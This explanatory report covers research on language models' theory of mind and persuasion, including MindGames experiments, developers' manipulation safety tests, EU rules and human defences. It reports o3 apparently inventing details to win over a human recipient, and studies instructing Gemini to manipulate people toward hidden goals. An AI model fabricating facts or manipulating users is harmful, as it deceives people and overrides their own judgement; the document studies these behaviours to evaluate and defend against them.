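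Newer models make fewer errors on theory of mind tasks. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini the Sally-Anne task and its second-order version. Only Grok made errors, all on the second-order stories. They then wrote 14 new stories with the kinds of changes Ullman had used. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it himself, and then reads the label, "nike shoes". When Claude answered without first reasoning in writing, it said Jake believes the box contains shoes. On ten of the 14 stories, Claude scored 10 out of 10 with written reasoning and 7 out of 10 without it.

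Nearly every model failed the other four stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Nothing seems to hide the flower, so Adu should see it when he comes home. Claude's written reasoning classed the story as a standard false-belief task and concluded, "He will look for it where he left it." Models may fail these stories because they apply the rule that people look for things where they left them, which is enough to pass the original Sally-Anne task. De Haan and colleagues think it more likely that the models cannot picture the scene. Four stories are too few to show which explanation is right.

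Even the models of autumn 2026 make many mistakes on harder questions about what one character thinks another thinks. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested them on 1,800 questions. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each got 59% right, Gemini 3 Flash 58% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 46%. These runs did not use the models' extended thinking, so the scores may understate what the models can do. With a method called HOPTRACE, all four scored between 70% and 73%. SimToM, a perspective-taking method in which the model first works out what a character knows, made little difference to GPT-6 Sol's and Claude's scores and lowered Gemini's to 41%. Telling people to take someone else's perspective did not make them more accurate either.

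*PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses 525 dialogues, written by language models, in which one character persuades another. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can tell what each character wants, believes and intends. GPT-4o identified what the persuader wanted 99% of the time, which is easy because it never changes. It identified the recipient's changing wishes only 50% of the time, or 69% when told to reason step by step, while three graduate students scored 85%. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, had labelled most of the answers about the recipient's wishes, so some of GPT-4o's answers may have been marked wrong only because they differed from DeepSeek-V3's.

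Two further questions asked which strategy the persuader would use next and whether a strategy was effective. GPT-4o scored 73% on the first, and the students scored 87%. The correct answer was whatever the persuader in the dialogue did next, so this question tests whether a model can predict someone else's choice. On the second, even a small Llama model scored 96%, perhaps because the recipients in these dialogues always end up agreeing to the proposal or at least considering it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they test only an observer's understanding. A model may correctly predict that Bob will mention the history of the botanical garden, but fail to choose a suitable argument if it has to persuade Alice itself.

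### Three proposals and four missing facts

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests the model as the persuader in a task called MindGames. The persuader and a recipient discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The recipient likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of these things, and knows only five of the nine effects. The persuader knows all nine and has to get the recipient to choose a particular proposal.

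Suppose the recipient likes safety, speed and trust equally. A proposal gets one point for each of these it raises and loses one for each it lowers. Effects the recipient doesn't know about count as zero. The persuader wants the recipient to choose proposal A.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score at first | After two facts | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect | Raises (unknown) | No effect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
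| B | No effect | Raises (unknown) | Raises (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | Lowers (unknown) | No effect | Raises | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At first the recipient prefers C. If the persuader discloses that A raises speed and that C lowers safety, the recipient switches to A. If the persuader also discloses that B raises both speed and trust, the recipient chooses B. To get A chosen, the persuader therefore has to disclose some facts and withhold others. Which facts to disclose also depends on the recipient's values. If this recipient disliked speed, the same two disclosures about A and C would leave A in last place, with a score of −1.

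These numbers are invented, but Moore and colleagues built every game to the same pattern. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two do damage and five make no difference. A persuader who states *n* facts at random, sometimes repeating one, wins with probability:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of never stating a damaging fact. The part in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts come up among the rest. The result peaks at 7.5% when *n* is 6.

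In the first version of the game, the recipient is a program that the researchers call a rational bot. GPT-4o sorts each message by whether the persuader is disclosing facts, asking what the bot knows or asking what it values, and the bot then gives a scripted reply. It answers questions truthfully, believes any facts it is told and volunteers nothing. It always chooses the proposal with the highest score, regardless of the persuader's charm, repetition or confident wording, and in a tie it keeps the one it favoured earlier.

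The researchers also vary what the persuader knows. In some games, the persuader can see what the bot values and knows, and could win with a single message. In the others, this information is hidden, so the persuader has to ask for it, work out which facts would change the bot's choice, and disclose only those. This process is planning theory of mind, and there are few other ways to win these games.

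### Models that argued before they asked

The 124 human participants won only 29% of games when the bot's values and knowledge were hidden and 22% when they were shown, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants never won, while others won every game they played. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, won 78% when it could see the information. When the information was hidden, it did significantly worse than people, and its success rate was not significantly different from Moore and colleagues' 10% benchmark for guessing. (The paper's figures for this rate are inconsistent, implying 10% in one place and 18% in another.) The four other models did about as badly.

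Differences in the transcripts may explain this result. People asked about everything the bot knew and valued in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. In its first message, o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose from 0% after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, while the models' success rates were about the same after one message as after eight.

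Moore and colleagues then changed the instructions for the hidden version, running 20 games with each change. A hint that the persuader might want to ask about the bot's preferences did not help. Showing o1-preview an example of a successful game raised its success rate from about 20% to 60%. Making it choose between asking and disclosing from a fixed menu at every turn raised the rate to 80%. With so few games, the true rate for the menu could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, but even the lower figure is far above o1-preview's rate with the ordinary instructions.

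So o1-preview could choose the right facts once it had the bot's answers, and mostly failed because it didn't ask. Moore and colleagues count this as a failure of theory of mind, since a persuader who recognizes that the other side has unknown beliefs and wishes will see the need to ask. It could also be a habit, since a model that has learned to respond to requests for persuasion with arguments will start arguing, whatever it might be able to infer about the recipient. The menu interrupts that habit but also reveals half the strategy, so success with it is weaker evidence of planning than success without it. Models that don't reason at length before answering asked more questions in every variation, in some cases in all their games, but won no more often.

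### From a bot to real recipients

In the 2026 paper, Moore and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoning model from April 2025, in three experiments. The first reused the rational bot and compared o3 with the people who had already played.

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot as recipients. The researchers assigned each recipient a set of values and paid them a dollar for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. Persuaders earned a dollar for each success. In the third experiment, recipients acted on their own values, so a persuader could also win by changing what the recipient cared about. The researchers estimated these values from a survey, and persuaders in the "shown" condition could see some of the answers. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or to o3.

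| Recipient | Values and knowledge | o3 succeeded | People succeeded | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | Yes |
| Rational bot | Shown | 65% | 22% | Yes |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% | No |
| Person with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% | Yes |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | No |
| Person with own values | Shown | 94% | 54% | Borderline |

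The last result is borderline. The difference has a p-value of 0.013 on its own, but the researchers tested seven hypotheses in that experiment, and a standard correction for this raises the p-value to 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

o3 did no better than guessing against the bot unless it could see the bot's values and knowledge. It did at least as well as human persuaders in every condition when the recipients were human. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without planning theory of mind, and that o3 is good at persuading this way.

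The researchers also counted how many questions each persuader asked about what the recipient knew or valued, and how many facts they disclosed.

| Recipient | Values and knowledge | Questions: o3 | Questions: people | Facts disclosed: o3 | Facts disclosed: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 4.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Rational bot | Shown | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
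| Person with assigned values | Shown | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 0.6 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Person with own values | Shown | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.8 |

In every condition, o3 disclosed far more information than people did. With recipients with assigned values, it asked more questions when it could already see the answers than when it could not. This is hard to explain if o3 was asking questions to learn about the recipient.

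### Does losing to the bot show a missing ability?

According to Moore and colleagues, people can use causal theory of mind, while o3 relies on associative theory of mind, which uses learned links. On this account, o3's approach would work well when the recipient's values are shown on the screen and badly when the persuader has to find them out.

Against the bot, o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions, nearly as many as people did, so a failure to ask can't be its whole problem. Timing can also be a problem, because a persuader in MindGames can't take a fact back, and a question that comes after the disclosures is often too late to help. In one published conversation, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust, and repeated the point in its next two messages. It didn't ask whether the bot liked these things until its fourth message, and the bot disliked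 both. o3 then defended A by claiming that the proposal's effect on safety was several times larger than its other effects. The game doesn't include effect sizes, and the bot ignored the claim.

This looks like poor planning, but planning theory of mind takes more than understanding minds, because the persuader also has to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information and think several messages ahead. Moore and colleagues accept that limits in these abilities could produce the same results. Such limits are a less likely explanation when all the information is on the screen, because o3 then won 65% of games and people only 22%. That leaves the difficulty of planning how to get information before using it, which o3 might find just as hard if the information were about a machine. The 2025 paper included a version that described the recipient as an automated system and avoided words like "think"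 and "believe". In this version, o1-preview asked about everything the bot knew and valued in more games than in the original. This is some evidence that the social setting was part of the difficulty, though the version ran for only 20 games.

The bot may also have put o3 at a disadvantage. People usually volunteer relevant information and show when they have misunderstood, and o3 learned from text written by people who do this. The bot instead repeated a stock phrase whenever a message contained neither a fact nor a question, which gave o3 very little information. Human persuaders did better against the same bot, so the game was not impossible, but they may have found it easier to recognise that they had to question the bot like a database.

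Persuaders may also have lost some games because GPT-4o sorted their messages incorrectly. When a person checked its labels on 74 messages, it had missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed something and 3 of the 17 that asked something. If the bot misses a disclosure, a persuader can lose even after sending the right messages. But these errors can't explain most of the gap, because GPT-4o also sorted o3's messages when the bot's values were visible, and o3 won ten times as often in those games.

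The fairest reading is that o3 did not show planning theory of mind in this game. It may still have had the ability, particularly since its predecessor failed at first but succeeded once it was given a menu.

### How o3 persuaded people

To check whether persuaders had won by disclosing the right facts, Moore and colleagues worked out what the rational bot would have chosen after each conversation with a human recipient. When recipients were assigned values that the persuader could not see, o3 persuaded them in 51% of games but would have persuaded the bot in only 2%. Human persuaders succeeded in 34% of games and would also have persuaded the bot in 2%. Almost none of these successes depended on picking out the two facts central to the game.

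Part of the difference comes from ties. When two proposals had the same score, the bot always stayed with its first choice, but a person could switch to the persuader's. Following the persuader was also often sensible. In the invented example, a recipient who trusts the persuader and moves from C to A gains a point, because C's effect on safety is worse than it looks. In 19% of games, recipients with assigned values ended up with a better proposal than the bot would have chosen, and they never ended up with a worse one. But their average bonus was only nine cents, so they seldom found the best one.

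Recipients also volunteered information. In a conversation about ocean energy, one told o3 that they cared most about the health of the oceans. o3 replied that proposal B was therefore the right choice, because reefs around its turbines would increase biodiversity by more than 20%. o3 could already see this recipient's survey answers, but a remark like that would have helped it just as much if they had been hidden. When recipients volunteer this information, a persuader doesn't need to ask for it, and the hidden condition becomes much like the one in which o3 could see the answers, where it had always done well.

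Moore and colleagues reply that this can't be the full explanation, because a persuader who had learned the recipient's values and planned around them would have disclosed facts that also convinced the bot. They are right that this strategy wins against the bot, but the bot responds only to the nine facts. If a persuader learns that someone cares about the oceans and then describes a proposal in terms of reefs and kelp, the argument is tailored to that person in a way that has no effect on the bot. The comparison therefore shows that o3 won by means other than selective disclosure, but not how much those means depended on what it had learned about the recipient.

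In the ocean conversation, o3 also seems to have used a simpler method, making up details. The game told o3 only whether each proposal would raise, lower or not affect three things. The turbines, the artificial reefs, the 20% and a 2% royalty for local towns do not appear in the game's description of the scenario. The recipient asked several follow-up questions about these details and ended up choosing B. An invented detail may work as well as a real one against a person who cannot check it, and it requires no knowledge of that person's mind.

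The researchers' own analysis gives little support to their suggestion that o3 may have won people over through the sheer volume of its information. Persuaders who disclosed more facts were not reliably more successful in either experiment. Longer messages were associated with less success when recipients had assigned values, and had no clear effect when recipients had their own. More claims were associated with more persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, but the model there could draw on everything it had learned about an issue, while a MindGames persuader has only nine real facts.

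People persuaded other people in much the same way. They had shown they could question the bot and plan around its answers, yet they asked recipients with their own values only 1.3 questions per game. Their disclosures to these recipients would have persuaded the bot in 4% of games, but they persuaded the recipients in 45%. This fits Ho and colleagues' suspicion that much everyday influence is habit. Moore and colleagues suggest that people may have an advantage over models like o3 when the recipient thinks hard about the argument instead of responding to cues such as confident wording, but they have not tested this.

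### What persuaders gained from seeing the recipient's values

MindGames also tests how much it helps persuaders to see the recipient's values and knowledge, because the researchers chose which persuaders were shown this information. Against the bot, the information raised o3's success rate by 59 percentage points but did not help human persuaders, who apparently made little use of it. Human debaters in Salvi and colleagues' experiment had the same difficulty using facts about their opponents.

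The results with human recipients are much less clear. When recipients had assigned values, seeing those values raised o3's success rate by 15 percentage points and people's by one, and neither gain was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out a large benefit or a small loss. If we treat every game as independent, the 95% interval runs from about −7 to 36 points for o3 and from about −17 to 20 for people.

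When recipients had their own values, o3 succeeded in 17 of 18 games (94%), up from 43%. A rise that large would make knowledge of the recipient extremely valuable, but with so few games, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 74%. The researchers excluded 65 of the 83 completed games in this condition because the recipient's first choice did not match the one predicted from the survey.

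Recipients made this choice before reading any messages, so o3 could not have influenced who was excluded. The exclusions could still have inflated the result, because they kept the recipients whose survey answers predicted their behaviour, the people about whom o3 had the most accurate information. In practice, a persuader would also meet people whose answers do not predict their behaviour. When Moore and colleagues kept all the completed games, the benefit of seeing the recipient's values was no longer statistically significant for o3, and it almost disappeared for people. However, o3's lead over people when values were hidden became significant, so the exclusions did not create o3's general advantage. The larger set of games is also flawed, because some of the added recipients may have favoured the persuader's proposal from the start, and those games count as successes whatever the persuader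 says.

The game is therefore better evidence that o3 could persuade people without asking what they knew or wanted than it is of how much that knowledge adds. A gain of 15 points would be useful, and it would be consistent with the very small benefit of personal data in the large trials of AI conversations, because those data were much less informative about what would change a person's mind.

### Models newer than o3

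o3 is now an old model, and its 6% against the bot should not be taken as a measure of current ones. The nearest test of a later generation comes from Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. They turned the Sally-Anne task round. Instead of asking where Sally will look, they asked the model to give Sally a false belief, by sending characters in and out of rooms and moving objects while nobody was watching. Some goals were second-order, such as making one character believe that another believes something, and the harder tasks combined up to three goals.

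For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the same beliefs arose and asked the model questions about it. They could then directly compare how well the model answered questions about beliefs with how well it brought those beliefs about. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about every belief |
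|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the questions and GPT-5 did worst, but the order reversed when they had to act. GPT-5 was also the only model that did better than the 40 human participants, who had first passed two simple tasks to show that they understood the game. Whether GPT-5 failed the questions about a task barely predicted whether it would fail the task itself.

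GPT-5's success on the false-belief tasks varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a military base, than people's did, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points compared with about 2. The psychologist Geoff Bird told a workshop of AI researchers that generalising across contexts is at the core of theory of mind (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026, in *ToM4AI 2026*). By that standard, GPT-5 was a little less human than its average score suggests, though Slater and colleagues note that one could not tell from even a perfect score whether a model reaches its answers as people do.

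The characters in this test have no wishes of their own and go wherever the model sends them without persuasion. The model doesn't need to ask them anything, so the test is more like the MindGames condition in which o3 already did well. It shows that at least one later model can plan several steps ahead to change what someone believes, so a general inability to plan around beliefs probably doesn't limit models of that generation. The test doesn't show whether they ask before they argue, but training can encourage that habit. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a persuader for changes in belief, it opened most conversations with a question. A model that reliably asked first would have most of what o3 lacked, since o3 beat people easily once it could see the answers.

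## Safety tests, rules and the recipient's own defences

A model that can change many people's minds could help a fraudster or propagandist, whether or not it understands those people. Developers' safety tests therefore mostly measure how much a model changes people's views, or how often it tries to, and rarely examine how it persuades them.

### How developers test for manipulation

OpenAI used to count persuasion among the main risks in its Preparedness Framework, the procedure it uses to judge whether a model is safe to release. By spring 2025, its recent models had reached "medium" risk in this category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). That April, the company removed the category. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

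In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI lists five conditions for tracking a risk: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not say there which condition persuasion fails, but the last seems likely, since opinions usually change slowly and can change back. For persuasion, the company now relies on its Model Spec (its written rules for how models should behave), on restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigating misuse.

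In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion one of its research categories, the areas it studies because they may become dangerous later. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. Rules on use are still worth having, but a ban on political campaigning would not help anyone notice that the next model is much more persuasive than the last.

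Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Under the current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google would then need a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model widely. It recommends only moderately strict security against theft of such a model, because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

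Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro was better at manipulating people than material made without generative AI, but not significantly better than earlier models, and that it stayed below the level at which Google would investigate further. Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide slow growth. Suppose five models in a row each gain two points, but each trial can detect only gains of at least four points. No report would show a significant improvement, although the total gain is ten points. A fixed alert level would eventually catch this, but Google's framework lets the company adjust the level if it judges that a model is still far from the threshold.

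Developers have continued to run such tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on harmful manipulation, which includes external testing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Counting tactics and counting changed minds

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine. Manipulation bypasses their reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this definition, manipulation is harmful even when it fails, because the attempt itself disregards people's right to decide for themselves.

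Researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their opinion on a topic from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a control group turned over information cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side. In one condition, the researchers told the model to pursue a hidden goal using particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Afterwards, participants rated their opinion again and decided whether to commit to an action in principle and whether to commit money, so the studies did not rely on reported attitudes alone.

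The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour. Results differed between countries and topics. King (2026) notes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the model was least effective on health. Models that used manipulative tactics more often did not consistently succeed more often, so a developer who only counts tactics in transcripts could misjudge how much a model influences people.

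However, participants in these studies may have changed their minds because of a sound argument in the same conversation rather than manipulation, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". The comparison with the cards also doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation, because a chat is longer and more engaging than a set of cards and lets participants ask questions. Comparing the two groups who talked with the model better isolates the effect of the manipulative instructions.

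Anthropic published an earlier and simpler test, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2024), in which people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading one argument for it. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, were about as persuasive as arguments written by people. The model had no conversation with the readers, so the test could not have detected whether asking about their views would make it more persuasive.

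Outside researchers have tested whether models will try to persuade, rather than how persuasive they are. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-4o and two Gemini models nearly always tried to persuade when asked to argue for controversial claims or conspiracy theories. They tried less often on clearly harmful topics. In later tests, GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse. A persuasive model that always refuses is harmless only until somebody finds a way round the refusal.

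### What is in force in the EU

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploits vulnerabilities due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only where the practice causes significant harm or is likely to. The ban took effect in February 2025. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month, but not this ban.

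A system can break this law without any theory of mind. In the MindGames conversation about ocean energy, o3 supported its case by citing turbines and reefs that it had apparently made up. A model that sold pensions with invented figures would be using a deceptive technique even if it could not infer what the buyer wanted.

The requirement of significant harm is harder to apply. Suppose an assistant talks a million customers into buying warranties that are each worth €20 less than they cost. No customer loses much, but together they lose €20 million. The Act covers harm to groups as well as individuals, so a regulator might add up the losses, though it would still have to show that the assistant manipulated people and did not just advertise. Akbulut and colleagues test for small harms, partly because these may add up to a large harm to society, and partly because causing serious harm in an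 experiment would be unethical.

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to assess the most capable models for harmful manipulation, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. OpenAI must therefore still consider manipulation, even though it removed persuasion from its own framework. The Act itself requires providers to assess and reduce serious risks from these models, whether or not they sign the Code. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to an August report by The Next Web.

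Since the same date, the Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Providers do not have to tell people what the system is trying to get them to do.

### What a theory-of-mind test would add

Developers could use a game like MindGames to measure how much more persuasive a model becomes when it has information about the recipient. If the increase is large, they have a reason to restrict the data, for instance by denying the model access to a user's email while it recommends products. If there is no increase, such a restriction would do little for safety, and developers should pay more attention to false claims.

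The transcripts would also show whether a model looks for people's weaknesses. A system can exploit a widower's loneliness only if it notices that he is lonely, or at least responds to signs of it. An average shift in opinion across thousands of people could hide the fact that a model treats most of them fairly and a few very badly.

Developers should not treat a low score as reassuring. When o3 had to find out what the rational bot wanted, it did no better than guessing, yet it persuaded people at least as often as human persuaders did. A low score is evidence that a model can't persuade by working out what its target wants, but the model may still persuade in other ways, such as using a good general argument or inventing details.

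A low score may also result from how researchers ran the test. The earlier model o1-preview did far better when it had to choose from a menu whether to ask a question or disclose information. A company that wanted customers to reveal their worries could easily add such a menu. Google aims to test models with the kind of supporting software that someone misusing them would probably add, and doing so would be sensible here too.

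The hidden condition is also becoming less realistic. People now connect personal agents to their email, calendars and shops so that the agents can act for them. No trial here has measured how persuasive such an agent is, but it may already have much of the information that the hidden condition withholds. An agent that has read a user's messages to her sister may know, without asking, that she worries about money. If o3 had the relevant facts for half its recipients and had to ask the rest, its success rate against the bot would be about 36%, the average of its rates in the two conditions. That would be six times its rate in the hidden condition. The difference would probably be smaller with human recipients, whom o3 often persuaded without those facts.

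Persuaders in MindGames saw a neat list of the other person's values. A model with access to someone's inbox would have to find the few messages that reveal what matters to that person, possibly among thousands about parcels and meetings. Researchers could test whether it can do this with volunteers who play a character and read that character's invented inbox. The model would get the character's inbox, another character's inbox, or none. If it persuaded volunteers better with the right inbox than with the wrong one, it must have found and used something about that character. King writes that Google plans to study how agentic capabilities, audio, video and images affect manipulation.

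Even this would miss an advantage that a personal agent has when its user has trusted it for months, because a participant who talks to a model for ten minutes has little reason to trust it.

A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either. In the food truck example, Grace used the same skill to give honest advice as to lie about free T-shirts. A model that couldn't work out what users believe would be worse at both lying and tutoring, so a developer who trained this ability away would lose much of what makes the model useful. It makes more sense to combine the score with tests of how the model uses the ability, such as measuring how often it deceives people when it has a goal but no instruction to manipulate them.

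### Publishing a method for training persuaders

Han and colleagues published the code for ToMAP, their AI persuader that uses estimates of the other side's views. They acknowledge a significant risk that people will misuse persuasive models to manipulate opinions or spread misinformation. They promise expert scrutiny, a controlled release of their models, and guidelines that discourage malicious use. They believe users should know when an AI is persuading them and be able to opt out. They strongly discourage experiments in which people don't know they are talking to an AI, because the change of opinion could be irreversible. The human recipients in the MindGames trials didn't know they were talking to an AI.

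Restricting the release of a trained model achieves less if the code is public. The models that ToMAP started from are also free to download, so someone with suitable hardware could train a similar persuader without contacting Han and colleagues. Guidelines will help careful companies avoid mistakes, but propagandists can ignore them.

The best argument for publishing the code is that other researchers can check the work. Han and colleagues conclude that estimating the recipient's attitudes is crucial, because a persuader trained without those estimates did much worse. Others could retrain both persuaders and find out how much of the difference was due to chance. They could also use the code to practise detecting manipulation or to train models that resist manipulation.

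Releasing ToMAP probably doesn't help propagandists much, either. ToMAP shifted agreement by an average of 17.5 points across three recipient models, compared with 17.3 for Gemma 3 and 17.0 for DeepSeek-R1, which are both free to download and which the team didn't specially train to persuade.

However, ToMAP is about one ninth the size of that Gemma model and less than one two-hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1, so it would be much cheaper to run in millions of conversations. The method might also make larger models more persuasive. The biggest concern is that somebody could train a model on people instead of a simulated recipient. The training only needs a measure of how much each argument persuaded the recipient, and a company with many users could use clicks or purchases as that measure. Nobody has shown that ToMAP's training makes a model more persuasive to people, which is a good reason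 to regard the existing release as low-risk. The case for releasing code would be weaker for a method shown to work on people.

Safety tests raise the same problem, because a procedure that measures how much a model influences people could also supply the reward for training it. Google has published everything other researchers need to repeat its manipulation studies, and Han and colleagues already use topics from Anthropic's persuasion test to evaluate ToMAP. But if developers kept such materials secret, outsiders would have to rely on the developers' own claims about how manipulative their models are. Publishing the questions and procedures but withholding the participants' conversations would keep most of the benefit of secrecy, because a persuader could learn most from the conversations.

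### Children who understand what an advertisement is for

Google recommends only moderate security for manipulative models, partly because society can defend itself. One defence is the recipient's own theory of mind, since someone who asks what a speaker is trying to achieve can discount what the speaker says. This is the human version of the "sales resistance" that Krebs and Dawkins expected in animals.

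Research on whether theory of mind helps people recognise persuasion has mostly looked at children and advertising. McAlister and Cornwell's 2009 study examined how theory of mind contributes to preschoolers' knowledge of persuasion. In *Development and Persuasion Understanding* (2015), Matthew Lapierre reports that primary-school children with better theory of mind better understood selling intent, the aim of getting people to buy something, even after he accounted for age and language. The children understood persuasive intent, the aim of changing what people think or want, less well than selling intent.

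This order makes sense. A child can know that a cereal advert is there to sell cereal just by linking adverts with shops. To understand why the advert shows a group of laughing friends, the child has to realise that somebody wants him to believe the cereal will make him popular. Thinking about what someone else is trying to make him believe is closer to second-order theory of mind.

In *Development and Persuasion Processing*, Lapierre (2013) studied 79 children aged 6 to 9 and their parents. Children with less developed theory of mind were less likely to understand why television shows adverts. But the children who asked their parents for more products were those with weaker executive function or those who struggled to control their reactions to exciting things. Lapierre urges caution about the findings on executive function because he tested so many hypotheses. If they hold up, children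 may understand that an advert is trying to sell them something and still want the product.

Training experiments provide better evidence of cause. *Theory-of-mind training improves children's resistance to being lured away by strangers* starts from the problem that children remain vulnerable to such lures even though adults often warn them. Its first study involved 121 children. A warning about strangers may fail because a friendly man looking for his lost puppy doesn't seem like the stranger in the warning. A child who understands that people can lie to get what they want has a reason to doubt the man's story.

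Similar training made other children more likely to lie about a sticker or a disappointing gift, so the same lessons may help a child both to deceive and to resist deception. The lessons may also make children suspicious of everyone. To check for this, an experiment should test whether trained children still cooperate with adults who make honest requests, such as a familiar teacher. Refusing a stranger is also easier to judge than resisting an argument, because a child should never leave with the stranger, whatever he says, whereas an adult talking with an AI has to reject bad arguments and accept good ones.

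### Does it help to know that the persuader is an AI?

For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some readers that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

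People do react to AI authorship in other ways. Palmer and Spirling (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Argue in Convincing Ways About Politics*, found that people preferred human arguments to a language model's when they knew who had written each one. The two results are compatible, because people can be persuaded by an argument even if they dislike its source.

A label also leaves out the most important fact, which is what the persuader wants. Suppose a woman is choosing between two savings plans, A and B, and has no idea which is better. An honest adviser would recommend the better plan 90% of the time, while one who earns a commission on A would always recommend A. The adviser recommends A. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in it should depend on what she knows about the adviser:

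| What she knows about the adviser | How sure she should be that A is better |
|---|---|
| Honest | 90% |
| Equally likely to be honest or paid | 63% |
| Paid to recommend A | 50% |

Learning only that the adviser is an AI changes none of these figures, unless she thinks an AI is more likely to be working for the seller. If she learns about the commission, the recommendation gives her no useful information. The figures are invented, and they apply to a recommendation given without supporting facts. An adviser on commission could still give her true facts about A that she can check, although she should wonder which facts it left out.

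Participants in Google's manipulation studies were in much the same position as a user who sees only the label. They discussed a topic with a model and later answered questions about their impressions of it, but the studies hid its goal from them. The model still changed their beliefs and behaviour.

Older research on human persuaders suggests that knowing a persuader's goal helps people resist. In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) pooled experiments on warnings and found that people who knew a persuasion attempt was coming were generally less persuaded by it. These warnings disclose an intent to persuade, not just who wrote the message, so the result doesn't conflict with the one on labels. The effect may be weaker in a long conversation with a model that can answer each doubt as it comes up.

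Researchers could test this by giving one group no label, telling a second that the persuader is an AI, and telling a third that the AI has instructions to make them choose plan A. Plan A should be the better choice for half of each group. If the third group rejected plan A equally often whether or not it was the better choice, the warning would have made people more suspicious without making them better at judging the advice. Researchers could also measure participants' theory of mind beforehand to see whether those who are better at reading others' intentions need the warning less.
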